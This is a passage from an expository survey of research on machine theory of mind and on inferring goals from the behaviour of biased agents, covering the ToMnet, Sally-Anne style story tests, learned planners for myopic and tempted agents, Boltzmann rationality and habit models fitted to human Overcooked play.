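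Rabinowitz and colleagues expect that this method will not scale in its present form, for two reasons. The observer needs access to other agents' beliefs during training, which is easy to arrange in a simulation, but people reveal their beliefs much more sparingly. There are also far too many possible beliefs for a network to predict them all. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that people cope by working out what someone believes about a particular matter when they need to.

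An observer might get around the shortage of labels by learning from its own mental states, although Rabinowitz and colleagues warn that such data may be biased and noisy. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) explores this idea. After training on 15 maps, a network with a component for beliefs predicted an agent's target correctly 58% of the time, compared with 51% for a network without one. That was the largest gap for any number of training maps.

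Other designers train on intentions instead. In the Overcooked study by Ni and colleagues, a network modelled on the ToMnet learns from labels that the game supplies, such as whether a cook intends to fetch an onion. The cook's actions soon reveal an intention like that, but they might not reveal a mistaken belief about what is in the pot until the soup is ruined, and the network has no label for that belief.

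### Appearance and reality

Ho and Griffiths write that the ToMnet captures false beliefs only "to a certain extent". Their doubt that standard networks can separate appearance from reality rests on experiments with written stories. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues generated thousands of short stories on the Sally-Anne pattern. In a typical story, the milk is in the fridge, Sally leaves the kitchen, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. The network then has to identify where the milk was at first, where it really is, where Sally will look for it, or where Anne thinks Sally will look.

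Nematzadeh and colleagues tested four kinds of network with built-in memory or reasoning components. The best version of each network answered perfectly when each story contained one episode. With several episodes in a row, overall accuracy ranged from 82% to 94%, and no network reached the 95% required to pass. Adding irrelevant sentences at random lowered the range to 77% to 89%.

The detailed results fit the objection less well than the summary does. When asked where Sally would look in the harder false-belief stories, one network was right only 17% of the time and another 56%, but the other two passed. All four failed the question about where the milk had been at the beginning, which involves nobody's beliefs. Nematzadeh and colleagues conclude that the networks struggle to distinguish inconsistent states of the world, whether the conflict is between past and present or between a belief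 and the facts. That problem is broader than false belief, and a network could have it and still give the right answer about Sally.

The finding probably does not apply to the ToMnet, which does not answer questions about a text and already processes the earlier part of a game separately from the current position. Nematzadeh and colleagues themselves mention that the ToMnet correctly predicts behaviour in a false-belief situation. However, the objection does fit one of the ToMnet's results, the soft limit of sight. When the network predicts a reaction to a swap that the agent could not have seen, the true state of the maze has influenced a prediction that should depend only on what the agent knows.

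Newer networks handle the stories better. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained small language models from scratch on only synthetic Sally-Anne stories. The models answered questions about what one character believes with nearly 100% accuracy. They had never trained on questions about what one character thinks another believes, yet with three containers to choose from, they answered 56% to 79% of these correctly, depending on the complexity of the story, compared with 33% for guessing. The smallest model had only 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Wang and Wang supplied the correct belief as the answer to every training question, so their result is little evidence about whether a network could learn the same thing from behaviour, but it counts against the idea that standard networks can't learn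 it.

### A memory-based observer and human judges

In *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) compared an artificial observer with human ones, although the artificial observer is not a neural network. It is a model of human memory based on instance-based learning theory, which holds that people decide by recalling similar past situations and how they turned out. The model stores each experience as a situation, an action and an outcome. Its estimate for an option is

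V = Σ p(i) × x(i)

where x(i) is the outcome of a stored experience and p(i) is the probability of recalling it. Recent and frequent experiences are easier to recall, and random noise makes recall imperfect. To turn the model into an observer, Nguyen and Gonzalez fill its memory with the recorded games of another agent.

In their first experiment, the observed agents learned by trial and error to reach the most valuable of four objects. The researchers called a maze complex if the most valuable object was at least four steps further away than the nearest other object, and simple if the difference was at most one step. In complex mazes, the agents more often settled for the nearby object by mistake, an error that resembles myopia but comes from incomplete learning.

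After observing an agent for 500 games, the memory model correctly predicted which object the agent would take in a new maze 60% of the time in simple mazes and 35% in complex ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Nguyen and Gonzalez then showed recordings of the agents to 198 people, who watched 20 games each and made predictions for six new mazes. People also did worse in complex mazes, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's in any condition. This does not show that people and the model are equally accurate, and people had far fewer games to learn from, but it suggests that people also find imperfect agents hard to predict.

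The second experiment used a version of the swap test with 100 agents of each of three types: agents that moved at random, agents that learned by trial and error, and agents that used the same memory model as the observer. When the swap was out of view, the observer's predictions matched the behaviour of both types of learning agent. When the swap was in view, they matched only the agents that shared the observer's memory model.

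Two features of this test limit the comparison with the ToMnet. The observer received the distance between the agent and the swap, so it did not have to discover that distance matters. The 198 participants took no part in the test, so the agreement with people covers goals and next moves but not false beliefs. (Participants did answer a separate questionnaire on false beliefs, and their scores did not correlate with how well they predicted the agents.)

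The random agents rarely went back to the old location, because they rarely headed for any particular place. The observer had learned that agents who have seen the swap stay away from the old location, so it wrongly treated the random agents as if they had seen it.

### False belief without biased belief

The agents with limited sight are wrong only because they lack information. After an agent steps on the subgoal, there is at least a 90% chance that an object it can no longer see is still where it was, since swaps happen only 10% of the time. Walking back is therefore a good bet, and an agent that finds the object has moved did not misjudge the odds.

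Training pushes the agents towards such good judgement. They earn more if they use what they see sensibly, and the researchers discarded the 13 worst players in every group of 33. The agents that report beliefs face more direct pressure, because their training penalises the difference between the report and the true state of the maze. They minimise that penalty by reporting accurate probabilities. An agent that was certain of a location but right only 90% of the time would incur a large loss the other 10% of the time, so training tends to remove overconfidence and wishful thinking.

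The agents still have faults that don't come from limited sight. Rabinowitz and colleagues noticed that agents with larger windows were often slow to react to a swap right beside them. They speculate that these agents can wait a step because the object will stay in view. But reacting one step late is very different from seeing the evidence and drawing the wrong conclusion.

Suppose an agent can see four squares in every direction, watches its favourite move away, and walks back to the old location anyway. Its observer has trained on equal numbers of short-sighted agents, which see one square, and far-sighted agents, which see four. When a swap happens three squares away, the short-sighted agents walk back 95% of the time and the far-sighted ones 5%. After seeing this agent walk back twice, an ideal observer would put the probability that it is short-sighted at 99.7%.

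The observer will then correctly predict that the agent will walk back a third time. But if the agent's favourite object is in plain view three squares away in the next maze, the observer will expect the agent to miss it, and the agent will go straight there. If the observer has already seen the agent do this, it has strong evidence for both types of agent, but neither type explains all of the behaviour well. An assistant that thought the agent was short-sighted would point out where the object had gone, which the stubborn agent already saw. To teach an observer the difference, a designer would have to add agents that see the swap but misjudge it.

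## Inferring the goals of myopic, tempted and overconfident agents

The false-belief experiments left out agents that see the evidence and misjudge it. Shah and colleagues simulated such agents, as well as agents that give in to temptation and agents that look only a few steps ahead, and tried to infer each agent's goals. They compared a network trained on agents that make only the random errors of Boltzmann choice with one trained on agents with the bias in question. If random error were a good stand-in for bias, the two networks would do about equally well.

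### A network that learns how an agent plans

An agent's behaviour depends on its reward and on its planner, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. Biases are part of the planner, so a myopic agent and an optimal one may have the same reward and still behave differently.

Shah and colleagues imitated the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate value iteration. Given a maze and the reward on each square, it outputs the probability of each action on each square. Its weights determine how it works out the consequences of a move, so training can make it a myopic or reckless planner as well as a good one.

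The method has two stages:

1. The network receives mazes with known rewards, together with the agents' policies. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the policies.
2. The network receives a new maze and an agent's policy, but not the rewards. The weights now stay fixed, and the algorithm adjusts a guess about the rewards until the output matches the policy.

The experimenters ran the first stage on optimal agents, Boltzmann agents or the biased agents themselves. With the biased agents, they had 8,000 demonstrations. They used 7,000 with known rewards for the first stage, and the network had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Each demonstration was an agent's complete policy for one maze, which reveals far more than a single walk through it would.

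The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring the true reward the resulting behaviour earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

### Building the biases

The mazes were 14 by 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and at least half the squares were free of walls. An agent could move in four directions or stay where it was, and any move could carry it sideways instead.

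Myopic agents planned over a short horizon, like the three-step agent in the corridor. (Whether people's mistakes look like this is a separate question, which researchers have studied in chess and other planning tasks.)

Two kinds of agent used hyperbolic discounting, which can make a preference reverse as time passes. Shah and colleagues give the example of people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but who take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. An agent with a fixed discount factor γ never changes its mind like this, because one more day of waiting always multiplies a reward's value by the same γ. In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that is t steps away has a present value of

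r / (1 + k × t)

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 0.2 per day, the $110 is worth 15.3 a month ahead and the $100 only 14.3. On the thirtieth day the $100 is worth 100, while the $110, still a day off, is worth 91.7.

The same thing can happen in a maze. Suppose a path leads past a reward of 3, four steps from the start, to a reward of 10, nine steps from the start, and the game ends when the agent collects either. With k = 1 per step, the 3 is worth 0.6 at the start and the 10 is worth 1, so the agent sets off for the 10. Three steps later, the 3 is worth 1.5 and the 10 only 1.43. A naive discounter, which expects its future self to share its present preferences, therefore takes the 3. A sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation and takes a 12-step detour if one stays far from the 3, because the 10 is still worth 0.77 by that route.

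The last two biases distort the agent's beliefs. An overconfident agent plans as if the most likely result of each move were more likely than it is, so it takes the shortest route along the edge of a penalty area. An underconfident agent treats that result as less likely than it is, so it makes long detours around penalties it would probably never have hit. Shah and colleagues chose these simple distortions because the best-known human errors about probability depend heavily on context. For instance, people overrate the chance of events they can easily recall, which has no obvious counterpart in a maze.

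Each agent came in two versions. One always took the action with the highest value under its bias, and the other applied Boltzmann choice to the same values. Including the unbiased agents, there were 12 kinds of agent.

### What the noise-trained planner missed

The table gives the reward obtained for the noisy agents, with the average for all 12 kinds in the last row.

| Agents whose goals the network inferred | Planner trained on Boltzmann agents | Planner trained on the same kind of agent |
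|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, noisy | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Naive discounters, noisy | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Sophisticated discounters, noisy | 74.5% | 98.8% |
| Myopic, noisy | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Underconfident, noisy | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| All 12 kinds | 79.7% | 89.5% |

The gap of almost ten points in the last row is a poor measure of what a network gains by learning a bias. Half of the agents in that average never make a random move, and the Boltzmann-trained planner did badly on all of them because it had learned to account for noise that was not there. Even on optimal agents, which have no bias to learn, it obtained 73.9%, compared with 86.9% for a planner trained on optimal agents by the same procedure. Learning the bias brought no benefit on average across the six noise-free kinds, since training on the same kind of agent and training on optimal agents both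 gave an average of 86.6%.

The noisy agents make a fairer comparison because both training populations contain random error and differ only in the bias. For the unbiased agents, both columns describe training on Boltzmann agents, and the results are nearly the same, as expected. In this comparison, learning the bias gains 21 points for naive discounters, 24 for sophisticated ones, about 5 for myopic agents and nothing for underconfident ones.

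Much of this pattern probably comes from the scoring. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer can score well once it knows where the best reward is, since it can go there and stay. An underconfident agent takes a strange route but usually ends up in the right place, so a planner that treats the detour as random still finds the right destination.

A naive hyperbolic discounter gives up the reward of 10 for the reward of 3 whenever it gets close enough to the 3, and the Boltzmann-trained planner can fit this behaviour only by assigning the 3 a higher value. A sophisticated discounter also takes the 3 if it starts right beside it, but from further away it walks around the 3. A planner that doesn't model temptation could easily misinterpret this detour as dislike. As in the café problem, the network can't learn about temptation from a population without tempted agents.

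Myopic agents also stop at the wrong reward, yet modelling them as noisy worked fairly well. One possible reason is that a myopic agent compares two rewards correctly when both are within its horizon. It therefore acts sensibly near the best reward, and the observer could see its policy on every square. Where no reward is within its horizon, a noisy myopic agent wanders at random, which Boltzmann choice describes well. A hyperbolic discounter, by contrast, misjudges even nearby rewards.

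The overconfident agents are the odd case, because the planner trained on them did worse than the one trained on noise. The difference may not be real, since each figure has a margin of about ±2.3 points. A variant that started from an optimal planner and then adapted to the overconfident agents scored 86.3%, slightly more than either, so the weak result probably comes from how well the network trained rather than from overconfidence itself.

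Training a planner on agents with Boltzmann noise still worked far better than training it only on optimal agents. On the noisy kinds of agent, the Boltzmann-trained planner averaged 85%, while the planner trained on optimal agents averaged 47%. On unbiased agents with Boltzmann noise, the planner trained on optimal agents obtained 8.5%.

### Predicting actions without finding the goal

A designer who cannot check an agent's true goal might check the network's predictions instead. Shah and colleagues tested this too. They kept the inferred rewards, moved the walls and measured how often the network predicted an agent's action correctly. For noisy naive discounters, the Boltzmann-trained planner was right 59.8% of the time and the planner trained on such agents 60.4%. Over all 12 kinds, the averages were 59.4% and 60.0%. A difference of 21 points in reward had shrunk to less than one point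 in prediction. (All the scores are low partly because many squares have several equally good moves.)

A third method did best at prediction and worst at inference. It had no known rewards and adjusted the planner and the guessed rewards together from scratch.

| Method, for noisy naive discounters | Reward obtained | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Planner trained on Boltzmann agents | 77.3% | 59.8% |
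| Planner trained on noisy naive discounters | 98.5% | 60.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 68.5% |

For all 12 kinds of agent, the method that started from scratch predicted actions better than the other two methods, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. An engineer who judged the methods by their predictions would still pick this one.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

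This failure has a mathematical explanation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a planner p that turns a reward R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer cannot help. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

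To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. This planner fits the person's behaviour perfectly and is compatible with every possible goal.

Less absurd explanations than this planner have the same defect. Suppose a café customer buys a doughnut every morning. The customer may want nothing in particular and follow a fixed routine, may want to do exactly what they do at each moment and never make a mistake, or may hate everything they do and always pick the worst option. All three explanations predict equally well that the customer will buy a doughnut tomorrow.

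Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, the usual scientific remedy for contrived ones, doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program that already contains the customer's policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three accounts of the customer, so these are close to the simplest explanations possible. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code. The true account of a person is therefore about as complex as its exact opposite, in which the person hates what they really love and always aims for the outcome they hate most.

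Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account has to be longer because it must specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and they state it as a conjecture. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived language could give any explanation a short description.

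They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are plausible and how rational people are. No observation can supply these beliefs. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Boltzmann choice with a positive β is one such assumption, because it rules out the customer who always picks the worst option.

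Shah and colleagues looked for weaker assumptions that would still be enough. They assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes, which rules out a separate explanation of its planning for every maze. This isn't enough on its own, because an agent that perfectly maximises one reward also perfectly minimises the opposite reward in every maze. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the agent's reward in some of the mazes, as in the version described above, or that the agent is close to optimal. In the second case, they train the network on 7,000 policies of simulated optimal agents, make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjust the planner and the rewards together.

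The optimal starting point raised the joint method's average reward from 2.6% to 86.4%, but most of the benefit of learning a bias disappeared. On the six noisy kinds of agent, this version averaged 85.8%, one percentage point more than the Boltzmann-trained planner. For noisy naive discounters it obtained 75.8%, slightly less than the Boltzmann-trained planner and far below the 98.5% of the planner trained with known rewards.

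The large gains for tempted agents therefore depended on 7,000 examples labeled with the agent's goal. Such labels are easy to produce for simulated agents, but Shah and colleagues did not test the method on people.

### The cost of a learned planner

Replacing a formula with a neural network also introduced errors. Shah and colleagues measured these errors by substituting exact value iteration for the network and inferring the rewards of optimal agents. The exact planner obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on optimal agents with known rewards.

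The exact planner also did well on noise-free biased agents, even though it did not model their biases. It averaged 95.8% across all noise-free agents, including the optimal ones, nine points more than networks trained on the agents they were judging. Exact planning with a slightly wrong model of the agent worked better than approximate planning with a learned model. This advantage did not extend to noisy agents, on which the exact planner averaged 48%.

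Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, and that for the foreseeable future designers will need a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known human biases. Better networks would weaken this conclusion, but the result for tempted agents doesn't depend on it, because both planners in that comparison were networks of the same design.

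### Adjusting the amount of noise

Shah and colleagues did not tune the noise in their Boltzmann agents to the bias they were trying to infer. A defender of random error could therefore argue that a biased person is simply a noisier person, and that a lower β would account for the difference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea using Bayesian inference with explicit formulas instead of a trained network, so approximate planning does not affect the results.

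Ghosal and colleagues simulated people walking across a 10 by 10 grid of coloured squares, and an observer had to infer how much each of the four colours was worth to them. In a calibration phase, the observer received 20 demonstrations with known rewards and chose the β that made those demonstrations most probable. It then received five demonstrations with an unknown reward. The researchers compared this fitted β with a default β of 1 and with an observer given the exact form of the bias.

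The simulated people made Boltzmann choices with β = 1, based on values distorted by the bias. The default noise level was therefore correct, and any gain from changing it came from using noise to account for the bias.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated myopia by lowering the discount factor. The fitted β led to better inferences than the default, both for myopia and for extremal bias, in which a person cares about the most intense moment of an experience and neglects the rest. In one test, the simulated people had both biases, and the researchers measured regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true one and 1 if the behaviour is no better than random. Regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true model of the biases. The margins of error are around 0.1, so the gap between the fitted β and the true model is too small to mean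 much here, but in other tests it was often large.

Fitting β brought no improvement for optimism. The best value of β changed with the reward the person was pursuing, so a value fitted in the calibration phase did not carry over to the next task. With extreme optimism or pessimism, no Boltzmann agent behaved much like the simulated person, whatever its reward. With extreme myopia, a Boltzmann agent could match the behaviour closely, but about equally well with every reward, so a good fit gave no evidence about the goal.

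A lower β can make an observer less confident in the wrong goal. For example, one of two options is worth 2 more to a person than the other, but a bias leads them to pick the worse one in four of five choices. The observer starts with even odds, and each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen option by exp(2β). At β = 1, the observer ends up with odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. If calibration on other tasks had shown that this person picks the better option only 55% of the time, the fitted β would be 0.1 and the odds would be 1.8 to 1.

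The lower β makes the observer less certain, but it still favors the wrong goal. An unsure assistant may at least ask before it acts. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when β is uncertain, because an observer that overestimates someone's rationality reads too much into their mistakes.

Ghosal and colleagues also had seven people demonstrate routes for five given rewards using deliberately slippery controls. For each reward, a β fitted to the person's demonstrations for the other four led to better inferences than the default β. Nobody knows these people's true biases, so the study compares amounts of noise rather than noise with bias. Ghosal and colleagues caution against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann choice.

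An observer that merely allows for mistakes also can't do better than the person it watches, because it doesn't know how the person went wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues credit this point to Paul Christiano in *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference*, the slides for a talk on their experiments.

### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues also used exact inference, and reached a harsher conclusion about noise. They simulated agents with various biases in small random environments, showed an observer between 3 and 30 moves, and measured how much probability it gave to the true reward. An observer that treated the biased agents as Boltzmann agents could end up giving the true reward less probability than it did before seeing any moves.

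Their example of the problem is a myopic agent on a frozen lake with holes in the ice. As in the corridor, the agent walks to the only reward within its horizon. The observer concludes that the more distant reward can't be much larger, however large it really is.

This result contradicts Ghosal and colleagues less than it appears to. Chan and colleagues used a fixed β of 10, which assumes a fairly competent agent, and Ghosal and colleagues warn against overestimating competence. As β approaches zero, an observer keeps its original beliefs, so a well-chosen β should prevent most of the damage. A similar cause may explain why Shah and colleagues found a milder result for myopia, since their Boltzmann agents were as noisy as the myopic ones and the observer saw complete policies instead of a few moves.

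An observer who models a bias as a low β, however, can't recover the information that the bias carries. Chan and colleagues found that when the observer knew the correct model and saw enough moves, nearly every type of bias they tried had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did. The only exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

On the frozen lake, a rational agent always makes the detour to a reward of 4, whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that looks five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing, so an informed observer can infer that reward's value from this agent's route but not from the rational agent's. In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four possible goals, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Fully identifying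 the goal would have given 1.39 units of information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70 units, and those who planned seven steps ahead revealed 0.004 because they all merged in much the same way.

Random error can be informative too. If one action is worth θ and the other nothing, a rational agent takes the first every time, whether θ is 1 or 2. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% if θ is 2, so an observer can work out θ from how often the agent takes it. This may explain the odd finding by Shah and colleagues that planners trained on the same kind of agent usually did better when the agents were noisy. The planners scored 98.5% with noise and 91.1% without it for naive discounters, and 95.6% and 81.0% for myopic agents.

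An observer's model of a bias can be useful without being exact. In many of the tests by Chan and colleagues, an observer that modelled the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. An observer that modelled myopia as heavy discounting also beat the noise model when the agent actually had a short horizon, and vice versa. For a designer who suspects that people are short-sighted, a rough guess at the kind of short-sightedness may be more useful than a careful estimate of β.

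### How fast the damage grows

The harm done by a noise model also depends on how far the person's behaviour departs from it. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a slightly wrong model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is far from the truth. The construction is artificial because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the observer happens to see.

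Under an additional assumption, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence measures how far apart the two sets of action probabilities are, and c is a constant that depends on how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward. The assumption is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this natural-sounding assumption fails.

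For myopia, they also bound the divergence itself, using the gap between the person's discount factor and the model's. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9, the bound is 50. A divergence that large would mean that the model typically assigned the person's actions a probability e⁵⁰ times too low, so the bound excludes almost nothing.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three small gridworlds, an agent could cross dangerous ground to a valuable goal or stop at a nearer square worth less. Hong and colleagues made the agents increasingly myopic, or increasingly overconfident about where their moves would take them, while the observer kept assuming noisily optimal behaviour. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the agents diverged from that assumption, so treating a mild bias as noise caused only a small error.

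They then repeated the test with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the reward, which here was the pad's position. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which is a systematic error. Hong and colleagues trained a network to copy the recorded play (behaviour cloning) and gradually mixed its predictions into a near-optimal model of the player. The closer the mixture came to the human recordings, the more accurately the observer located the pad.

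## Predicting real people's play in Overcooked

The Lunar Lander observer had to work out where the player was trying to land. In the cooking game Overcooked, the goal is known, because both players want to serve as much soup as possible. So if a model can't predict people's moves, it is probably wrong about how they make mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings of the game to compare Boltzmann choice with a model in which people can have habits.

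### The kitchens and the players

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for instance by picking up an onion.

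Each kitchen makes cooperation awkward in its own way. The cooks easily collide in Cramped Room. Coordination Ring is a loop, so they get in each other's way unless they walk round it in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup without the other.

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. They discarded games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have managed alone. This removed the worst players and left 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens.

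The Overcooked study tested whether agents that had trained only with copies of themselves could cooperate with people. This training, called self-play, has produced excellent players of Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake loses points for both players. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. They waited for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

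Carroll and colleagues divided the recordings into two halves and used each half to train a network by behaviour cloning, so that it copied the players' actions. One network became a training partner for new agents. The other, which they called the human proxy, took the place of a person in tests. Agents that had trained with the first network scored far more points with the proxy than self-play agents did. With 60 real people, the advantage was smaller but still significant. (That comparison leaves out games in which people seemed more interested in obstructing the agent than in cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play falls just short of significance.)

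Carroll and colleagues mention another possible explanation for this result. A network that copies people behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters a wider range of situations, and plain noise might have worked just as well. They did not rule this out, but they thought it unlikely because agents trained with several different partners had much the same trouble, as did a planning program that can handle any situation.

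### No better than guessing

Laidlaw and Dragan used the three kitchens described above to test how well various models could predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far in the game. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, the same average loss that Rabinowitz and colleagues used for the ToMnet.

Lower scores are better, and a uniform guess among the six actions scores ln 6, or about 1.79. Laidlaw and Dragan published their scores only as bar charts, but the ranking is clear. Neither the Boltzmann model nor a self-play agent used to predict human play did better than a uniform guess in any of the three kitchens. A behaviour-cloned network trained on other people's games did far better.

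Pauses explain part of this failure. More than half of the recorded actions were "stay", perhaps often because people cannot think or press keys fast enough to act at every step. The Boltzmann model evidently gave these pauses too little probability, since it predicted people better when Laidlaw and Dragan removed every pause from the test. Pauses can affect the score a great deal. If a player stands still 60% of the time, a forecaster who knows only this and gives each of the other five actions 8% scores 1.32.

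Even with the pauses removed, the Boltzmann model still predicted players' moves less well than behaviour cloning did. For each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan show an example of a player who returned to the same situation several times in one game and made the same poor move each time, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different move.

### Why the model cannot learn a habit

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to a whole trajectory, meaning the complete sequence of situations and actions in a game:

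P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜ))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at step t, and the sum runs over all the steps. This looks as if it could link a person's early actions to later ones, since it gives a single probability to the whole game. But one fixed policy π produces the same probabilities, so the formula splits into separate factors for each step:

P(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …) = P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

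To predict the action at step t, one divides the probability of the game up to and including that action by the probability of the game up to the situation just before it. Every earlier factor appears in both and cancels out, which leaves

P(aₜ | everything before) = π(aₜ | sₜ)

This is why the Boltzmann model kept predicting route B for the person who always walked to work by route A. If the reward were unknown, earlier actions could affect the prediction by changing the observer's guess about what the person wants. In Overcooked the reward is known, so observing someone play for three minutes doesn't change how this model predicts they will act.

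### Drawing a whole policy at random

The Boltzmann policy distribution uses almost the same formula, but applies it to policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but the person draws a policy once and then keeps it. An observer starts with these probabilities and updates them after every action, just as the ideal observer in the café updated its beliefs about types of customer, except that each type is now a possible policy.

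The walk to work by route A, B or C shows the difference this makes. Suppose 20% of walkers habitually take A, 70% take B (the best route) and 10% take C. Each walker takes their usual route on 90% of days and each of the other two on 5%. On an average day, 22% of walkers take A (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05). A model with independent noise and the same averages gives every walker a 22% chance of taking A each day. The table shows what happens when one person keeps taking A.

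| Days on A so far | Probability that A is the person's habit | Habit model: A tomorrow | Independent noise: A tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 82% | 75% | 22% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 89% | 22% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 22% |

The probability of four days of A in a row is about 1 in 430 under independent noise and about 1 in 8 under the habit model. Both models fit the crowd equally well on any single day, so a designer who checked only daily averages could not tell them apart.

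A kitchen allows too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. The network takes the current situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, called a latent vector, and outputs the probability of each action. It behaves like one particular player until the vector is replaced, which produces a new player.

Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of

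β × J(π) − d(π)

The first term favours players who score well. On its own, it would make every vector produce the same excellent player. The second term, d(π), is a penalty from another network, the discriminator, which classifies ten steps of play as coming from either the policy network or a player with a completely random policy. The penalty is high when the discriminator can easily distinguish the two. The policy network therefore has to produce players that are as varied as the random ones but still make soup.

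Each random player acts fairly consistently from moment to moment. Laidlaw and Dragan draw the player's action probabilities in each situation from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.2, so a typical player strongly favours a few of the six actions. They explain in the notes to their code that β sets how far a person falls short of the best play, while α sets how inconsistent the person is. Ordinary Boltzmann choice uses β for both, so it has to model a person who is consistently a little wrong as someone who is often careless.

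In a small test world, simulated players carried apples from a tree to a basket, walking round an obstacle on the way. The latent vector had only two numbers. After training, one controlled which side the player took on the way to the tree and the other controlled the side taken on the way back, although nobody had assigned them these roles. Once a player had gone round to the right, the model predicted that the player would do so again.

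### Testing the habit model on people

To predict people's actions in Overcooked, Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies and recorded a game with each. They then trained a transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) on these games to predict the next action from the play so far. The resulting observer network is much like the ToMnet. They trained it only on simulated players but tested it on real people.

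The transformer predicted real people's play nearly as well as the behaviour-cloned network did. The behaviour-cloned network had learned from other people's games in the same kitchen, while the transformer had at most three minutes of the current player's game. The two networks could score similarly without having learned the same things. Behaviour cloning learned how people generally play but couldn't adapt to an individual, because its predictions depended only on the current situation.

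Laidlaw and Dragan also changed parts of the method to test which ones mattered. Setting α = 1, which makes the simulated players less consistent, worsened the transformer's predictions of people in all three kitchens. This is evidence that the people had habits, and that simulated players with habits make better training data than erratic ones. A network that learned only from the current player, without training on simulated players, generally did worse too.

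A transformer trained on simulated players with completely random policies, which had habits but weren't trying to make soup, seemed to rival behaviour cloning. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded the pauses in people's play, its predictions were poor, because it had mainly learned that people often stand still. Predicting pauses must also explain some of the habit model's large lead over Boltzmann choice. With pauses excluded, the habit model still beat Boltzmann choice, but it predicted the right action slightly less often than behaviour cloning did.

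### Cooperating with a simulated person

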